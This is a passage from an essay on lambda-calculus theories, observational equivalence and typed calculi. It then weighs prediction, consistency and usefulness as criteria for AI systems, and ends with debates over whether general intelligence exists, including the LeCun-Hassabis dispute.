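Beliefs about the calculus can also take the form of equations. A theory, in this sense, is a set of equations between terms that includes every interconvertible pair and allows us to replace equals with equals. It is consistent if it doesn't make all terms equal. One bad equation is enough to ruin it. If $\text{TRUE}=\text{FALSE}$, then for any $a$ and $b$,

$$a=\text{TRUE}\;a\;b=\text{FALSE}\;a\;b=b.$$

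Suppose one system adds the equation $\Omega=\text{TRUE}$ and another adds $\Omega=\text{FALSE}$. They can't both be right, since together they would make TRUE equal FALSE. Yet each is consistent by itself. Giuseppe Jacopini proved in 1975 that adding an equation between $\Omega$ and any one term without free variables (variables that no $\lambda$ introduces) never causes a contradiction.

Running programs also can't prove either system wrong. Both theories agree with the result of any computation that halts, because both include every interconvertible pair. They disagree about terms like $\Omega\;a\;b$, which equals $a$ in the first theory and $b$ in the second. But running that term never produces a result, so a bet on it would never pay out and neither system would lose money.

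A theorem that Corrado Böhm proved in 1968 shows where this freedom ends. If two normal forms are different, there are inputs that make one return TRUE and the other FALSE. The theorem leaves aside one trivial difference, that between a function $M$ and the wrapper $\lambda x.M\,x$, which passes its input on to $M$ and does nothing else. For the numbers 2 and 3, the inputs NOT and TRUE will do:

$$2\;\text{NOT}\;\text{TRUE}\to\text{TRUE}\qquad3\;\text{NOT}\;\text{TRUE}\to\text{FALSE}$$

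Anyone who accepts $2=3$ must also accept $\text{TRUE}=\text{FALSE}$, and then every other equation. Apart from the wrappers, consistency determines which finished results are equal, so the remaining choices concern computations that don't finish.

Even there the choice isn't completely free. Consider a relative of $\Omega$ that makes three copies instead of two. Let $w=\lambda x.x\,x\,x$ and $\Omega_3=w\,w$. One step turns $\Omega_3$ into $w\,w\,w$, which is $\Omega_3\,w$, so the term grows forever. Now suppose that $\Omega_3$ equals the function $I=\lambda x.x$, which returns its input unchanged. Then

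$$I=\Omega_3=\Omega_3\,w=I\,w=w.$$

But $I$ and $w$ are different normal forms, so by Böhm's theorem, equating them makes all terms equal. $\Omega$ can consistently equal $I$ but $\Omega_3$ can't, even though neither halts.

It is tempting to avoid the whole issue by declaring all terms without a normal form equal, on the grounds that none of them has a result. That is inconsistent as well. The terms $\lambda x.x\;\text{TRUE}\;\Omega$ and $\lambda x.x\;\text{FALSE}\;\Omega$ both contain a loop that never goes away, so neither has a normal form. Give each of them the input TRUE, however, and the loop drops out:

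$$\text{TRUE}\;\text{TRUE}\;\Omega\to\text{TRUE}\qquad\text{TRUE}\;\text{FALSE}\;\Omega\to\text{FALSE}$$

If the original terms were equal, TRUE would equal FALSE. An unfinished computation can contain usable parts, much as an endless list has a first entry.

### What another program could notice

Computer scientists often choose between such theories with a rule called observational equivalence. Two terms are equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes whether a larger program halts. This rules out both theories of $\Omega$. TRUE and FALSE have already halted, while $\Omega$ never halts, so $\Omega$ equals neither.

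This rule is attractive because it ties a term's meaning to what the term does. Someone who replaces part of a program with an equivalent part can be sure that no user will notice. But the rule comes from an interest in using the terms, not from consistency alone, and it leaves open what counts as halting.

We can wait for a complete normal form, or only until the outermost layer of the result has settled, as when we read the first entry of an endless list. The choice affects which terms are equal. Let $J$ be a term for which $J\,x$ becomes $\lambda y.x(J\,y)$. It wraps its input in a function, then wraps that function's input in the same way, and so on without end. $J$ therefore has no normal form, whereas $I$ is already in normal form, so the two terms differ under the first option. Under the second, no program can distinguish them. A user who needs the whole result has reason to choose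 the first option, while one who reads results piece by piece has reason to choose the second.

The rule is also much harder to apply than interconvertibility. If two terms are interconvertible, a long enough search will find the steps that connect them. But no search can reliably confirm that two terms are observationally equivalent, or that they aren't. For example, the term $P$ from above runs a computation and then returns TRUE. If the computation never ends, $P$ is equivalent to $\Omega$ and different from TRUE, but confirming either fact requires confirming that the computation never ends.

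The claim that two terms are equivalent has the form "for every program and every run of it that halts, there is a run of the other version that halts". The true statements that get a probability of zero in Sawin's theorem have the same form.

In principle, a builder could compare two terms with a finite check by trying both in every surrounding program of up to 20 symbols and stopping each run after a million steps. Suppose the notation has ten symbols and one in a thousand of the $10^{20}$ possible strings is a valid program. With two runs per program and a million runs a second, comparing a single pair of terms would take about 6,000 years. A sensible builder would try only the programs in which the terms are likely to appear, and she has to know what the system is for to identify those programs.

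### Random terms and long sums

Usefulness seems the obvious way to decide, since the calculus is a programming language and people want programs to do things. Suppose two systems each face two kinds of task. In the first, they get a random term and must say whether it has a normal form. In the second, they get a long calculation written as a lambda term and must give the last digit of the result.

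System A judges terms by their appearance, like the network above. Random terms repeat the same few patterns, so it answers 99% of these questions correctly, but it can't do the arithmetic at all.

System B reasons exactly and never guesses. It answers a question about a random term only if it can finish the run or prove that the run never ends, which it can do 60% of the time. But it recognizes numbers and works with them by ordinary arithmetic, and it gets all the arithmetic right. For example, five 2s in a row equals $2^{65{,}536}$, and B finds the last digit without writing the number out. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, and 65,536 is a multiple of 4, so the last digit is 6.

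| Share of tasks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% random terms, 5% arithmetic | 94.1% | 62.0% |
| 10% random terms, 90% arithmetic | 9.9% | 96.0% |

The ranking reverses when random terms make up about 72% of the tasks. Nothing in the calculus itself is a reason to choose a share above or below that. A designer of programming tools who wants a quick warning about code that might loop has good reason to choose A, but A would be of no use to an accountant.

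The Legg-Hutter measure has the same dependence on weights, but here ignorance of the environment can't explain it, since both systems work in a world with a short, known rule. Even "random" tasks of the first kind aren't neutral, because they depend on how often the generator produces a variable, a function or an application. If it produces many applications of functions that copy their inputs, loops will be common. If it never produces a function that uses its input more than once, every term will halt, because each step makes the term smaller.

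The ranking also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two, and no answer scores zero. On a hundred random terms, A scores $99-2=97$ and B scores 60. If a wrong answer loses 50 points instead, perhaps because the program will run in a pacemaker, A scores $99-50=49$ and B still scores 60. B then ranks first even on random terms, which had seemed to suit A.

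### When terms become statements

Someone who wanted a more thoroughly consistent system might try to make it reason inside the lambda calculus, with terms as its statements. Church and the logician Haskell Curry originally had a similar plan, as both set out to found logic on functions. Stephen Kleene and Rosser found contradictions in both men's logics in 1934, according to *History of Lambda Calculus*, a set of online notes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haskell Brooks Curry (1900-1982)* says that the consistent core of Curry's first system, which is essentially equivalent to the lambda calculus, became a prototype for functional programming languages.

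Curry later found a much shorter contradiction, which people now call Curry's paradox. It uses the same trick as $\Omega$. For any function $F$, let

$$X=(\lambda x.F(x\,x))(\lambda x.F(x\,x)).$$

One step turns $X$ into $F(X)$. Programmers use this for recursion, in which a function calls itself. We can add a symbol $\Rightarrow$ for "implies" and define $F$ as $\lambda x.(x\Rightarrow A)$, where $A$ is any statement. Then $X$ is interconvertible with $X\Rightarrow A$. If $A$ is $2=3$, for example, $X$ means "if this statement is true, then $2=3$".

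1. Suppose $X$ is true.
2. $X$ equals $X\Rightarrow A$, so that is true as well.
3. From $X$ and $X\Rightarrow A$, we get $A$.
4. We reached $A$ by supposing $X$, so we have proved $X\Rightarrow A$ without supposing anything.
5. But $X\Rightarrow A$ equals $X$, so we have proved $X$.
6. From $X$ and $X\Rightarrow A$, we get $A$.

So $2=3$, and the same argument proves any other statement. The argument doesn't use negation, so changing the rules for "not" won't block it. The calculus without $\Rightarrow$ is consistent, and the rules for "implies" are the ordinary ones. The inconsistency comes from combining those rules with the freedom to apply any term to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Combinatory Logic*, an article about Curry's version of the calculus, connects self-reference with the liar paradox and Russell's paradox, and calls it remarkable that the untyped system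 nonetheless allows self-application.

One remedy keeps all the terms and restricts the logic. Before supposing $X$ in step 1, we have to prove that $X$ is a meaningful statement, which we can't do for Curry's $X$. In his thesis, Czajka develops strong systems of this kind and proves them consistent by constructing models of them. The strongest contains all of classical higher-order logic, in which "for all" can range over properties as well as objects. We can do a great deal of mathematics in such a system and still write $\Omega$, but our proofs need extra steps to show that the statements in them are meaningful.

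### Programs that always halt

The better-known remedy restricts which terms are allowed. In a typed calculus, every term has a type, and a function of type $A\to B$ accepts only inputs of type $A$ and returns results of type $B$. Church published a simple version in 1940. Church's calculus does not allow $x\,x$, because $x$ would need type $A\to B$ as the function and type $A$ as the input. These can't be the same type, since $A\to B$ is always longer than $A$. The calculus also excludes $\Omega$ and Curry's $X$, and every term in it has a normal form.

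We can also read the types as statements, with the arrow meaning "implies". The function $\lambda x.x$ has type $A\to A$, which means "$A$ implies $A$". TRUE has type $A\to(B\to A)$, which means "if $A$, then $B$ implies $A$". Both are truths of logic. In general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the terms that have types correspond to the provable formulas of a fragment of intuitionistic logic, where proving something means constructing it. People call this the Curry-Howard correspondence, after Curry and William Howard, and sum it up as "programs are proofs".

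On this reading, halting guarantees consistency. Suppose a term without free variables had type $A$, where $A$ is an arbitrary statement. It would halt at a normal form of the same type. But a normal form without free variables has to begin with a $\lambda$, so it is a function, and its type must contain an arrow. Since plain $A$ has no arrow, no such term exists, and so there is no proof of an arbitrary statement.

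The price is that such a language can't express everything a computer can do. Take any language in which every program halts, and list its programs from numbers to numbers as $p_1,p_2,p_3$ and so on. Now define

$$d(n)=p_n(n)+1.$$

A computer can calculate $d(n)$ by finding the $n$th program, running it on $n$ and adding 1, and the calculation always halts. But $d$ isn't on the list, because it differs from $p_1$ on the input 1, from $p_2$ on the input 2, and so on. A language of this kind therefore can't compute everything a universal computer can, so it isn't Turing-complete. It also can't express an interpreter for its own programs, because adding 1 to the interpreter's output for $p_n$ on the input $n$ would give $d(n)$.

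The simplest typed calculus is very weak, but richer ones can express practically every useful function that always halts. They can't express open-ended searches. For example, a typed program can check the first trillion even numbers for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, but it can't keep searching until it finds one, because if the conjecture is true, the search will never end.

Restricting the terms also changes what the other targets measure. If every term halts, a forecaster that always assigns probability 1 to halting has a Brier score of zero and never contradicts itself. This doesn't show any forecasting skill, because the designer of the calculus removed every hard case.

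We could try to get the searches back by adding recursion to a typed calculus as a new operation, fix. For any function $F$, $\text{fix}\,F$ becomes $F(\text{fix}\,F)$, just as Curry's $X$ became $F(X)$. The operation has type $(A\to A)\to A$. Read as logic, this type means that if $A$ implies itself, then $A$ is true. Every proposition implies itself, so every proposition is true. The "proof" of $A$ is $\text{fix}\,(\lambda x.x)$, a program that has type $A$ but loops forever without returning a result.

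This is why Demski, in *Progress in Logical Priors*, calls the "programs are proofs" motto misleading. He writes that Turing-complete languages seem to correspond to trivial logics, in which you can prove anything from anything, and that there is no consensus on how to treat their programs as proofs. He is right if any program of type $A$ counts as a proof of $A$. His complaint doesn't apply to proof checkers that accept only programs they can show to halt, or to languages that give a possibly endless computation a different type from a finished one.

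Demski wrote his paper on logical priors partly to show that representing beliefs as logical statements has advantages over representing them as programs. For example, logical statements allow inference in any direction, while a program runs in only one. As he worked on the paper and heard from colleagues, he concluded that he had overstated the argument, because a somewhat program-like representation could have the same features.

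## Do the three criteria converge in more capable systems?

Most of the systems that have so far met one of the three criteria (prediction, consistency and usefulness) but failed another were weak in some obvious way. One network predicted orbits without learning the law of gravitation, and another gave different probabilities to interconvertible lambda terms. Perhaps the criteria give different results only for systems like these. A system that could reach almost any goal would have to know how the world works, and it would have removed any inconsistency that made it worse at reaching its goals. If so, the criteria would give the same result for strong systems, and a builder could aim at whichever one is easiest to measure.

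### Reading a model from an agent's choices

The best support for this hope is a theorem that links usefulness to prediction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent which can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. They make four assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
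- The agent always sees which state it is in, and it never chooses at random.
- A goal is a list of steps to complete in order, such as "get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such lists. The length of the longest list is the goal's depth.
- For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

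From the agent's choices alone, we can then calculate an estimate $\hat p$ of the probability $p$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

To see how, imagine a robot and a door that sticks. Each push opens the door with probability 0.3, and the door then closes by itself. We don't know the probability and can't look inside the robot, but we can give it a goal with two alternatives:

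- press the left button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times
- press the right button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times

The robot can't change the odds, so it only has to choose the more likely alternative. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, so for $k=2$ a perfect robot presses the right button. The chance of at most three is 65%, so for $k=3$ it presses the left one. We try each $k$, see the robot switch at 3, and conclude that the door opens about three times in ten. With 100 pushes it switches at 30, which gives a finer estimate.

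An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but the bound limits the error. With a hundred pushes, which make a goal of depth 201, the error is at most 0.05 if the robot's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible. If its chance is only guaranteed to be at least 10% of the best possible, the error could be 0.14 at that depth, but it falls below 0.02 at a depth of 20,001. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model if it meets the 10% threshold on very long goals.

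Accuracy of this kind also brings some coherence. If an action has five possible results and each estimated probability is within 0.01 of the true one, the estimates add up to within 0.05 of 1.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then estimated the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices. For goals of depth 600, the average error fell from 0.155 for the agents with the least training to 0.031 for those with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's last assumption. However, each agent had built an explicit model from its training data and planned with it, so the experiment shows that we can recover a model from behaviour, but not that agents trained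 without a model acquire one.

A robot that decides between "at most three openings" and "more than three" is in effect answering a question about a probability, so its answers reveal the probability. The proof requires goals like this for every transition in the environment. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent doesn't need a model if all its goals concern the result of its next action, because it only has to know which action is best. If the left button is more likely to open a door than the right one, the agent should press left, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

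### Does inconsistency cost anything?

A second argument links usefulness to consistency. Suppose a system prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a cent to exchange any drink for one it prefers. It starts with tea, pays for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again. It now has its original drink and three cents less, and it is willing to repeat the trades. This argument is analogous to the betting argument for coherent probabilities, but applies to preferences.

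Arguments of this kind are called coherence arguments. Their usual conclusion is that an agent risks avoidable losses unless it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Training, competition or the system's own efforts should remove such losses, so capable systems will be consistent if the argument is right.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above every other. The drinker may enjoy exchanging drinks enough to pay a cent each time. A robot that spins on the spot all day is maximizing a utility function that values spinning. Shah concluded that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, and if he is right, it can't imply usefulness either.

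The main reply, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021), accepts this logic but makes the weaker claim that coherence arguments still describe a pressure toward consistency. If a system already has preferences, and conflicts among them leave it with less of what it prefers, it has a reason to resolve those conflicts. This is plausible, and it would explain why capable systems might tend to become more consistent. But the strength of the pressure depends on how much the system loses by being inconsistent, and a chess program with circular preferences about drinks would lose no games because of them.

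The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems proves that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid strategies that are worse than an available alternative. One example of the gap involves completeness, the axiom that any two options can be compared. Suppose an agent has a ticket for a trip to the sea. It has no preference between that trip and a trip to the mountains, and a $10 change in the price of either wouldn't give it one. It might exchange the sea trip for the mountain trip, then exchange that for the same sea trip at a price $10 higher, losing $10 for nothing.

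The agent could prevent this by completing its preferences. But it could also follow a simple rule of never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. It would then refuse the second exchange and lose nothing, even though no single utility function describes its preferences.

One commenter discussing Thornley's post, *There are no coherence theorems*, replied that Thornley would have to argue more convincingly against completeness and rule out other ways of constructing sure losses. The dispute is also partly about what should count as a "coherence theorem". Still, the example is enough to show a builder that requiring a system to avoid sure losses doesn't settle whether it should have complete preferences. Avoiding sure losses also doesn't make a system useful, since an agent that always presses the left button can have consistent preferences.

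### Free evidence

We could also argue in the other direction, from knowledge to usefulness. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

Suppose the building firm thinks there is a 40% chance of rain. Cancelling costs $5,000, and rain on fresh concrete costs $10,000. Pouring has an expected cost of $4,000, so the firm will pour. Now suppose it can get a free forecast. Half the time the forecast is "wet", which raises the chance of rain to 70%, and half the time it is "dry", which lowers it to 10%. The firm would cancel after "wet" and lose $5,000, and it would pour after "dry" at an expected cost of $1,000. Its average cost with the forecast is $3,000, so the forecast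 is worth $1,000.

The forecast can't have a negative value because the firm is free to ignore it. In general, let $f(a,k)$ be the probability of seeing result $k$ multiplied by the expected utility of action $a$ given that result. Then

$$\sum_k\max_a f(a,k)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_k f(a,k).$$

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each result, while on the right it has to pick one action for all of them. The two sides are equal if the same action is best whatever the result, so evidence that could never change a decision has no value.

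Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now* that information is "free" only if getting it takes no money or time and requires giving up no other opportunities. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that anyone should read everything on a subject before writing about it. According to Torsell, Good himself required the cost of making and using an observation to be negligible. If the firm receives a trillion free sensor readings and can process a million a second, it will finish in about twelve days, long after it has to decide about the concrete. The proof leaves out this processing time because it assumes that the agent immediately updates all its probabilities and finds the best action.

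Ahmed and Salow doubt the theorem even when looking is free. Their example is a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, which you can read only to within one position. A bet on "odd" costs 60 cents and pays $1, and so does a bet on "even". Before you look, each has a 50% chance of winning, so you take neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance tells you only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you bet on "even" and lose. The same happens at every position, so looking always loses you 60 cents.

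The example works only if you can't tell exactly what your evidence is. If you knew that the glance had left exactly 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, you could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow admit that philosophers dispute whether evidence works this way. The theorem also has a less controversial limit that matters more for a builder. It compares a system with the same system after it has learned something extra, so it doesn't cover two systems that know different things.

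### Knowing the wrong nine things

Suppose an environment has ten independent features. Each day, every feature has a 50% chance of being 1 and is otherwise 0. An agent names a value for the first feature and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. The other nine features never affect the reward.

Model X knows the first feature each day and guesses the rest. Model Y knows the other nine and guesses the first.

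| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss per day | 9 bits | 1 bit |
| Total Brier score per day | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Chooses correctly | 100% | 50% |

Y is a much better predictor by either scoring rule, but X is twice as useful. Both give coherent probabilities, so consistency doesn't favour either. Both also make the best possible use of their information, so better reasoning wouldn't change the result. Neither model has all of the other's information. If Y had all of X's information and more, Good's theorem would guarantee that Y's expected performance was at least as good as X's for any goal.

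Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a way to design models. A planner can start with a rough value $v$ for every state and improve it by adding the immediate reward $r$ to the average value of what comes next:

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. This step is called a Bellman update. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same updates.

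In our example, X is value equivalent to the real environment because the features it guesses don't affect the value of anything. Y isn't, because it assigns a value of 0.5 to both possible answers, when one is worth 1 and the other 0.

Grimm argues that a system with limited capacity should use it for a model like X, and that this principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go without being given a model of the rules. A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), adds that classical methods of learning a model ignore what the model is for, so they may focus on irrelevant detail. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also accepts that a world model doesn't need to capture every aspect of its environment.

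### When the criteria agree

X is more useful because the goal is so narrow. If every feature were equally likely to determine the reward, X would be right 55% of the time and Y 95%, so Y, the better predictor, would also be more useful. X is more useful only if the first feature determines the reward more than half the time.

Value equivalence leads to the same conclusion. If $v$ is 1 for one state and 0 for every other, the update is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the probability of reaching that state. A model that gives correct updates for every such $v$ must have every probability right. An X-like model is inadequate for a system whose goals are broad enough to involve every part of its environment.

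Agreement also requires ample computation. Suppose nine features are still fair, but the tenth is whether a fire breaks out, which happens one day in 1,000. The system can learn to predict only nine of the ten. Leaving out a fair feature adds 1 bit a day to its log loss. Leaving out the fire adds only about 0.01 bits, because giving fire a probability of 0.1% every day is nearly always a good forecast. The system of this size with the lowest log loss therefore doesn't learn to predict fires, although the building's owner would prefer one that does.

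A system with room for all ten features doesn't face this choice. AIXI is the extreme case, but no program can compute its actions. The Richens theorem allows a similar gap for rare events. At depth 201 with $\delta=0.1$, the permitted error for an event with probability 0.001 is about 0.003, so an agent could meet the requirement while treating the event as impossible.

The outcomes must also be checkable. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the Richens theorem to agents that choose at random and see only part of their environment, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. But the goals still refer to the environment's real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if goals refer only to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, the agent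 can act perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. Two agents could then disagree completely about the hidden states and be equally useful, much as two people can hold conflicting theories of $\Omega$ without either ever losing a bet.

Even under good conditions, the criteria may agree only at the end of learning. X and Y will be equally good by every criterion once each has learned the features it lacks, but a builder has to compare them before that. Suppose each learns one more feature. Both reduce their log loss by 1 bit, so they make equal progress on the prediction target. On the original task, Y goes from choosing correctly half the time to always, while X doesn't improve.

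## Is there a general ability to aim at, and should research aim at it?

Prediction and usefulness come closest to agreeing when a system has very broad goals and plenty of computing power. Some researchers doubt that a builder can aim for such breadth. A few claim that general intelligence doesn't exist. Others claim that even if it does exist, it is a poor goal for research. This second claim needs a different argument, because a goal can be achievable without being worth pursuing. For example, it might be possible to build a tower ten kilometres high, but it would be a strange use of money.

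### No free lunch

The best-known mathematical argument against general intelligence comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. Roughly, if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods perform equally well, on average, on cases outside their training data.

A small example shows why. Suppose a function $f$ has two possible inputs, $a$ and $b$, and gives 0 or 1 for each. There are four such functions. A learner sees $f(a)$ and has to guess $f(b)$. A learner called Same guesses that the two values are equal, Opposite guesses that they differ, and Zero always guesses 0.

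| $f(a)$ | $f(b)$ | Same | Opposite | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong |

Each learner predicts correctly for two of the four functions. No other rule can do better, because whatever the value at $a$, two functions remain possible and they have different values at $b$. More data doesn't help. With ten inputs there are 1,024 possible functions, and after nine values are known, two functions still remain, with different values at the tenth input.

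The learners tie on the number of right guesses, but not if they give probabilities and we score them by log loss. A learner that always says 50% then loses exactly 1 bit per guess, while one that is 90% confident each time loses about 1.74 bits on average. The best forecaster in this world always says 50% and learns nothing from the data.

In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* (2022), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares the theorem's set-up to rolling dice. If a die roll sets a function's output for each input, the earlier rolls don't help predict the next one. But he argues that the real world isn't a uniform draw from all possible problems, and that inventing a technology is very different from guessing a secret die roll.

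This is a good reply. Suppose the two functions where $f(a)=f(b)$ have a probability of 40% each and the other two have 10% each. Then Same is right 80% of the time and Opposite 20%. The uniform average, by contrast, gives almost all its weight to patternless data. Byrnes points out that even Solomonoff induction does worse than chance forever on some strings of bits. But no program can print such a string, because Solomonoff induction's total log loss on a program's output never exceeds the program's length.

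The theorem rules out a learner that is best on every conceivable problem. It also shows that whether one learner is better than another depends on which problems are likely, just as the Legg-Hutter measure depends on its weights.

### Folding proteins and discussing grandmothers

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, used the theorem in a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes at length in *Response to Blake Richards* (2022). Richards correctly said that it covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody wants done, and that there is no such proof about the tasks we care about. Humans show that a high degree of generality is possible, and he thought that machines might exceed it.

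But he thought a designer always has to choose which kinds of problems to favor. He didn't expect any one system to predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about a family visit.

Byrnes answers that a system doesn't have to do all of this itself if it can build something that does. He imagines giving the mathematician John von Neumann, as a young man, the relevant scientific literature, a computing cluster and 30 years. Von Neumann might well produce a program that predicts protein structures. With a robotics lab or funding instead, he might produce a robot traffic guard or a factory for new materials. Protein folding has little in common with directing traffic, but working out what kind of system would solve the problem and then building it takes similar skills in both cases. An AI like von Neumann that was hopeless at writing advertisements could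 train another AI to write them.

Richards noticed in the interview that a society of specialists already works this way, and he wondered whether we should call it an AGI. Byrnes would call it one. He uses "general" to mean "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", which allows for exceptions.

I think Byrnes is right that this is a real ability and that it deserves a name. However, 30 years is a long time, and his description doesn't give a way to compare two systems that both partly have it. One system might build an excellent protein program in a week but never manage the traffic robot, while another might need a year for each. Byrnes wanted a term for a kind of system and accepts that the category has no sharp boundary, but someone trying to build such a system needs a more exact definition.

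### What psychologists mean by general intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker also considers the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He thinks of intelligence as using information to reach a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. For example, the same basketball strategy can be clever or stupid depending on whether the team wants to win or lose.

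One learning method can find strategies for opposite goals, even though the best strategy depends on the goal. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. With a different reward, it would learn suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces. Pinker's point still applies to comparing learning methods, since someone has to choose which goals to test them on.

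In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines, because different problems need different abilities and some abilities conflict. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their minds change so fast that they are poor at long-term planning.

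A simple program that estimates a temperature from noisy readings can have a similar conflict. If it moves its estimate halfway towards each new reading, it closes 87.5% of the gap within three readings of a sudden change. If it moves only a tenth of the way, it closes 27%. But when the temperature is steady, the fast version's estimate has a third of the variance of the noise, while the slow version's has about a twentieth. Neither version is better both after a sudden change and when the temperature is steady. With more memory, the program could keep both estimates and use whichever had been more accurate recently. Conflicts like this limit what a system can do with given resources, but they don't show that broad ability is impossible.

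People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use a statistic called general intelligence, or the *g factor*, to summarize what these scores have in common. Many researchers attribute *g* to a single underlying feature of the mind.

Correlations between test scores can't by themselves establish that a general ability exists. Suppose people have three unrelated abilities, $A$, $B$ and $C$, which vary equally from person to person, and three tests measure $A+B$, $B+C$ and $A+C$. Any two tests share one ability, so their scores have a correlation of 0.5. The sum of the three scores accounts for two thirds of their variation, which looks like a strong general factor, yet no ability contributes to all three tests. Now suppose instead that a single ability $G$ contributes to every test, and each test also needs one skill of its own that varies just as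 much. The correlations are again 0.5, so we couldn't tell from them which account was true.

According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan also objects that such tests reflect a culture's values and conditions at a particular time. Schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which would have been unthinkable a few hundred years ago, but they aren't necessarily more intelligent than adults were then.

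Still, *g* is useful for predicting how a person will do on one test from how they did on another. We can't assume this works for machines, because the correlations come from people, who have similar brains and often similar schooling. A pocket calculator, for example, does long division better than any person, but that doesn't mean it is good with words.

### The argument between LeCun and Hassabis

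Whether humans are general became a public dispute in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) reports his argument that computers beat us at chess, calculators at arithmetic, and many animals at other things. He said we seem general to ourselves because we judge by the problems we can think of, but "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine".

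Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, here meaning universal computers.

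Taken literally, Hassabis's claim about learning is too strong, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, however much time it has. A universal computer can, however, run any program it is given, so a sufficiently patient teacher could get a universal learner to carry out any computable task. But an ordinary laptop with enough memory can also run any program it is given, so this ability can't be what makes a brain more intelligent than a laptop.

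LeCun's argument has a similar weakness. Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors later restated it in terms of functions, saying that humans can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of the unimaginably many possible ones. For example, there are $2^{100}$ black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels, or about $10^{30}$. A rule that sorts them into two groups has to specify one bit for each picture, so most such rules take about $10^{30}$ bits to write down. No human could learn a rule that long, and no computer on Earth could store one. Every system we could build handles only a vanishingly small fraction of these rules, so we can't use that fraction to judge which systems are more general. Almost all the rules also have no pattern, so learning them would be useless.

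The two men also drew opposite conclusions from chess. LeCun said that humans are terrible at it because we don't have enough memory to search many lines of play. Hassabis was more impressed that people had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Like Byrnes, he judged people by their ability to come up with new things, while LeCun judged them by their performance at a given task.

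They hardly disagree about the facts, since both accept that humans lose to machines at chess and that finite systems specialize. Part of the dispute is about the name. LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent. One reader discussing the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* remarked that this would meet most people's definition of AGI. LeCun prefers the term "advanced machine intelligence" (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*).

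### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In February 2026, Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues proposed a replacement for AGI called *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

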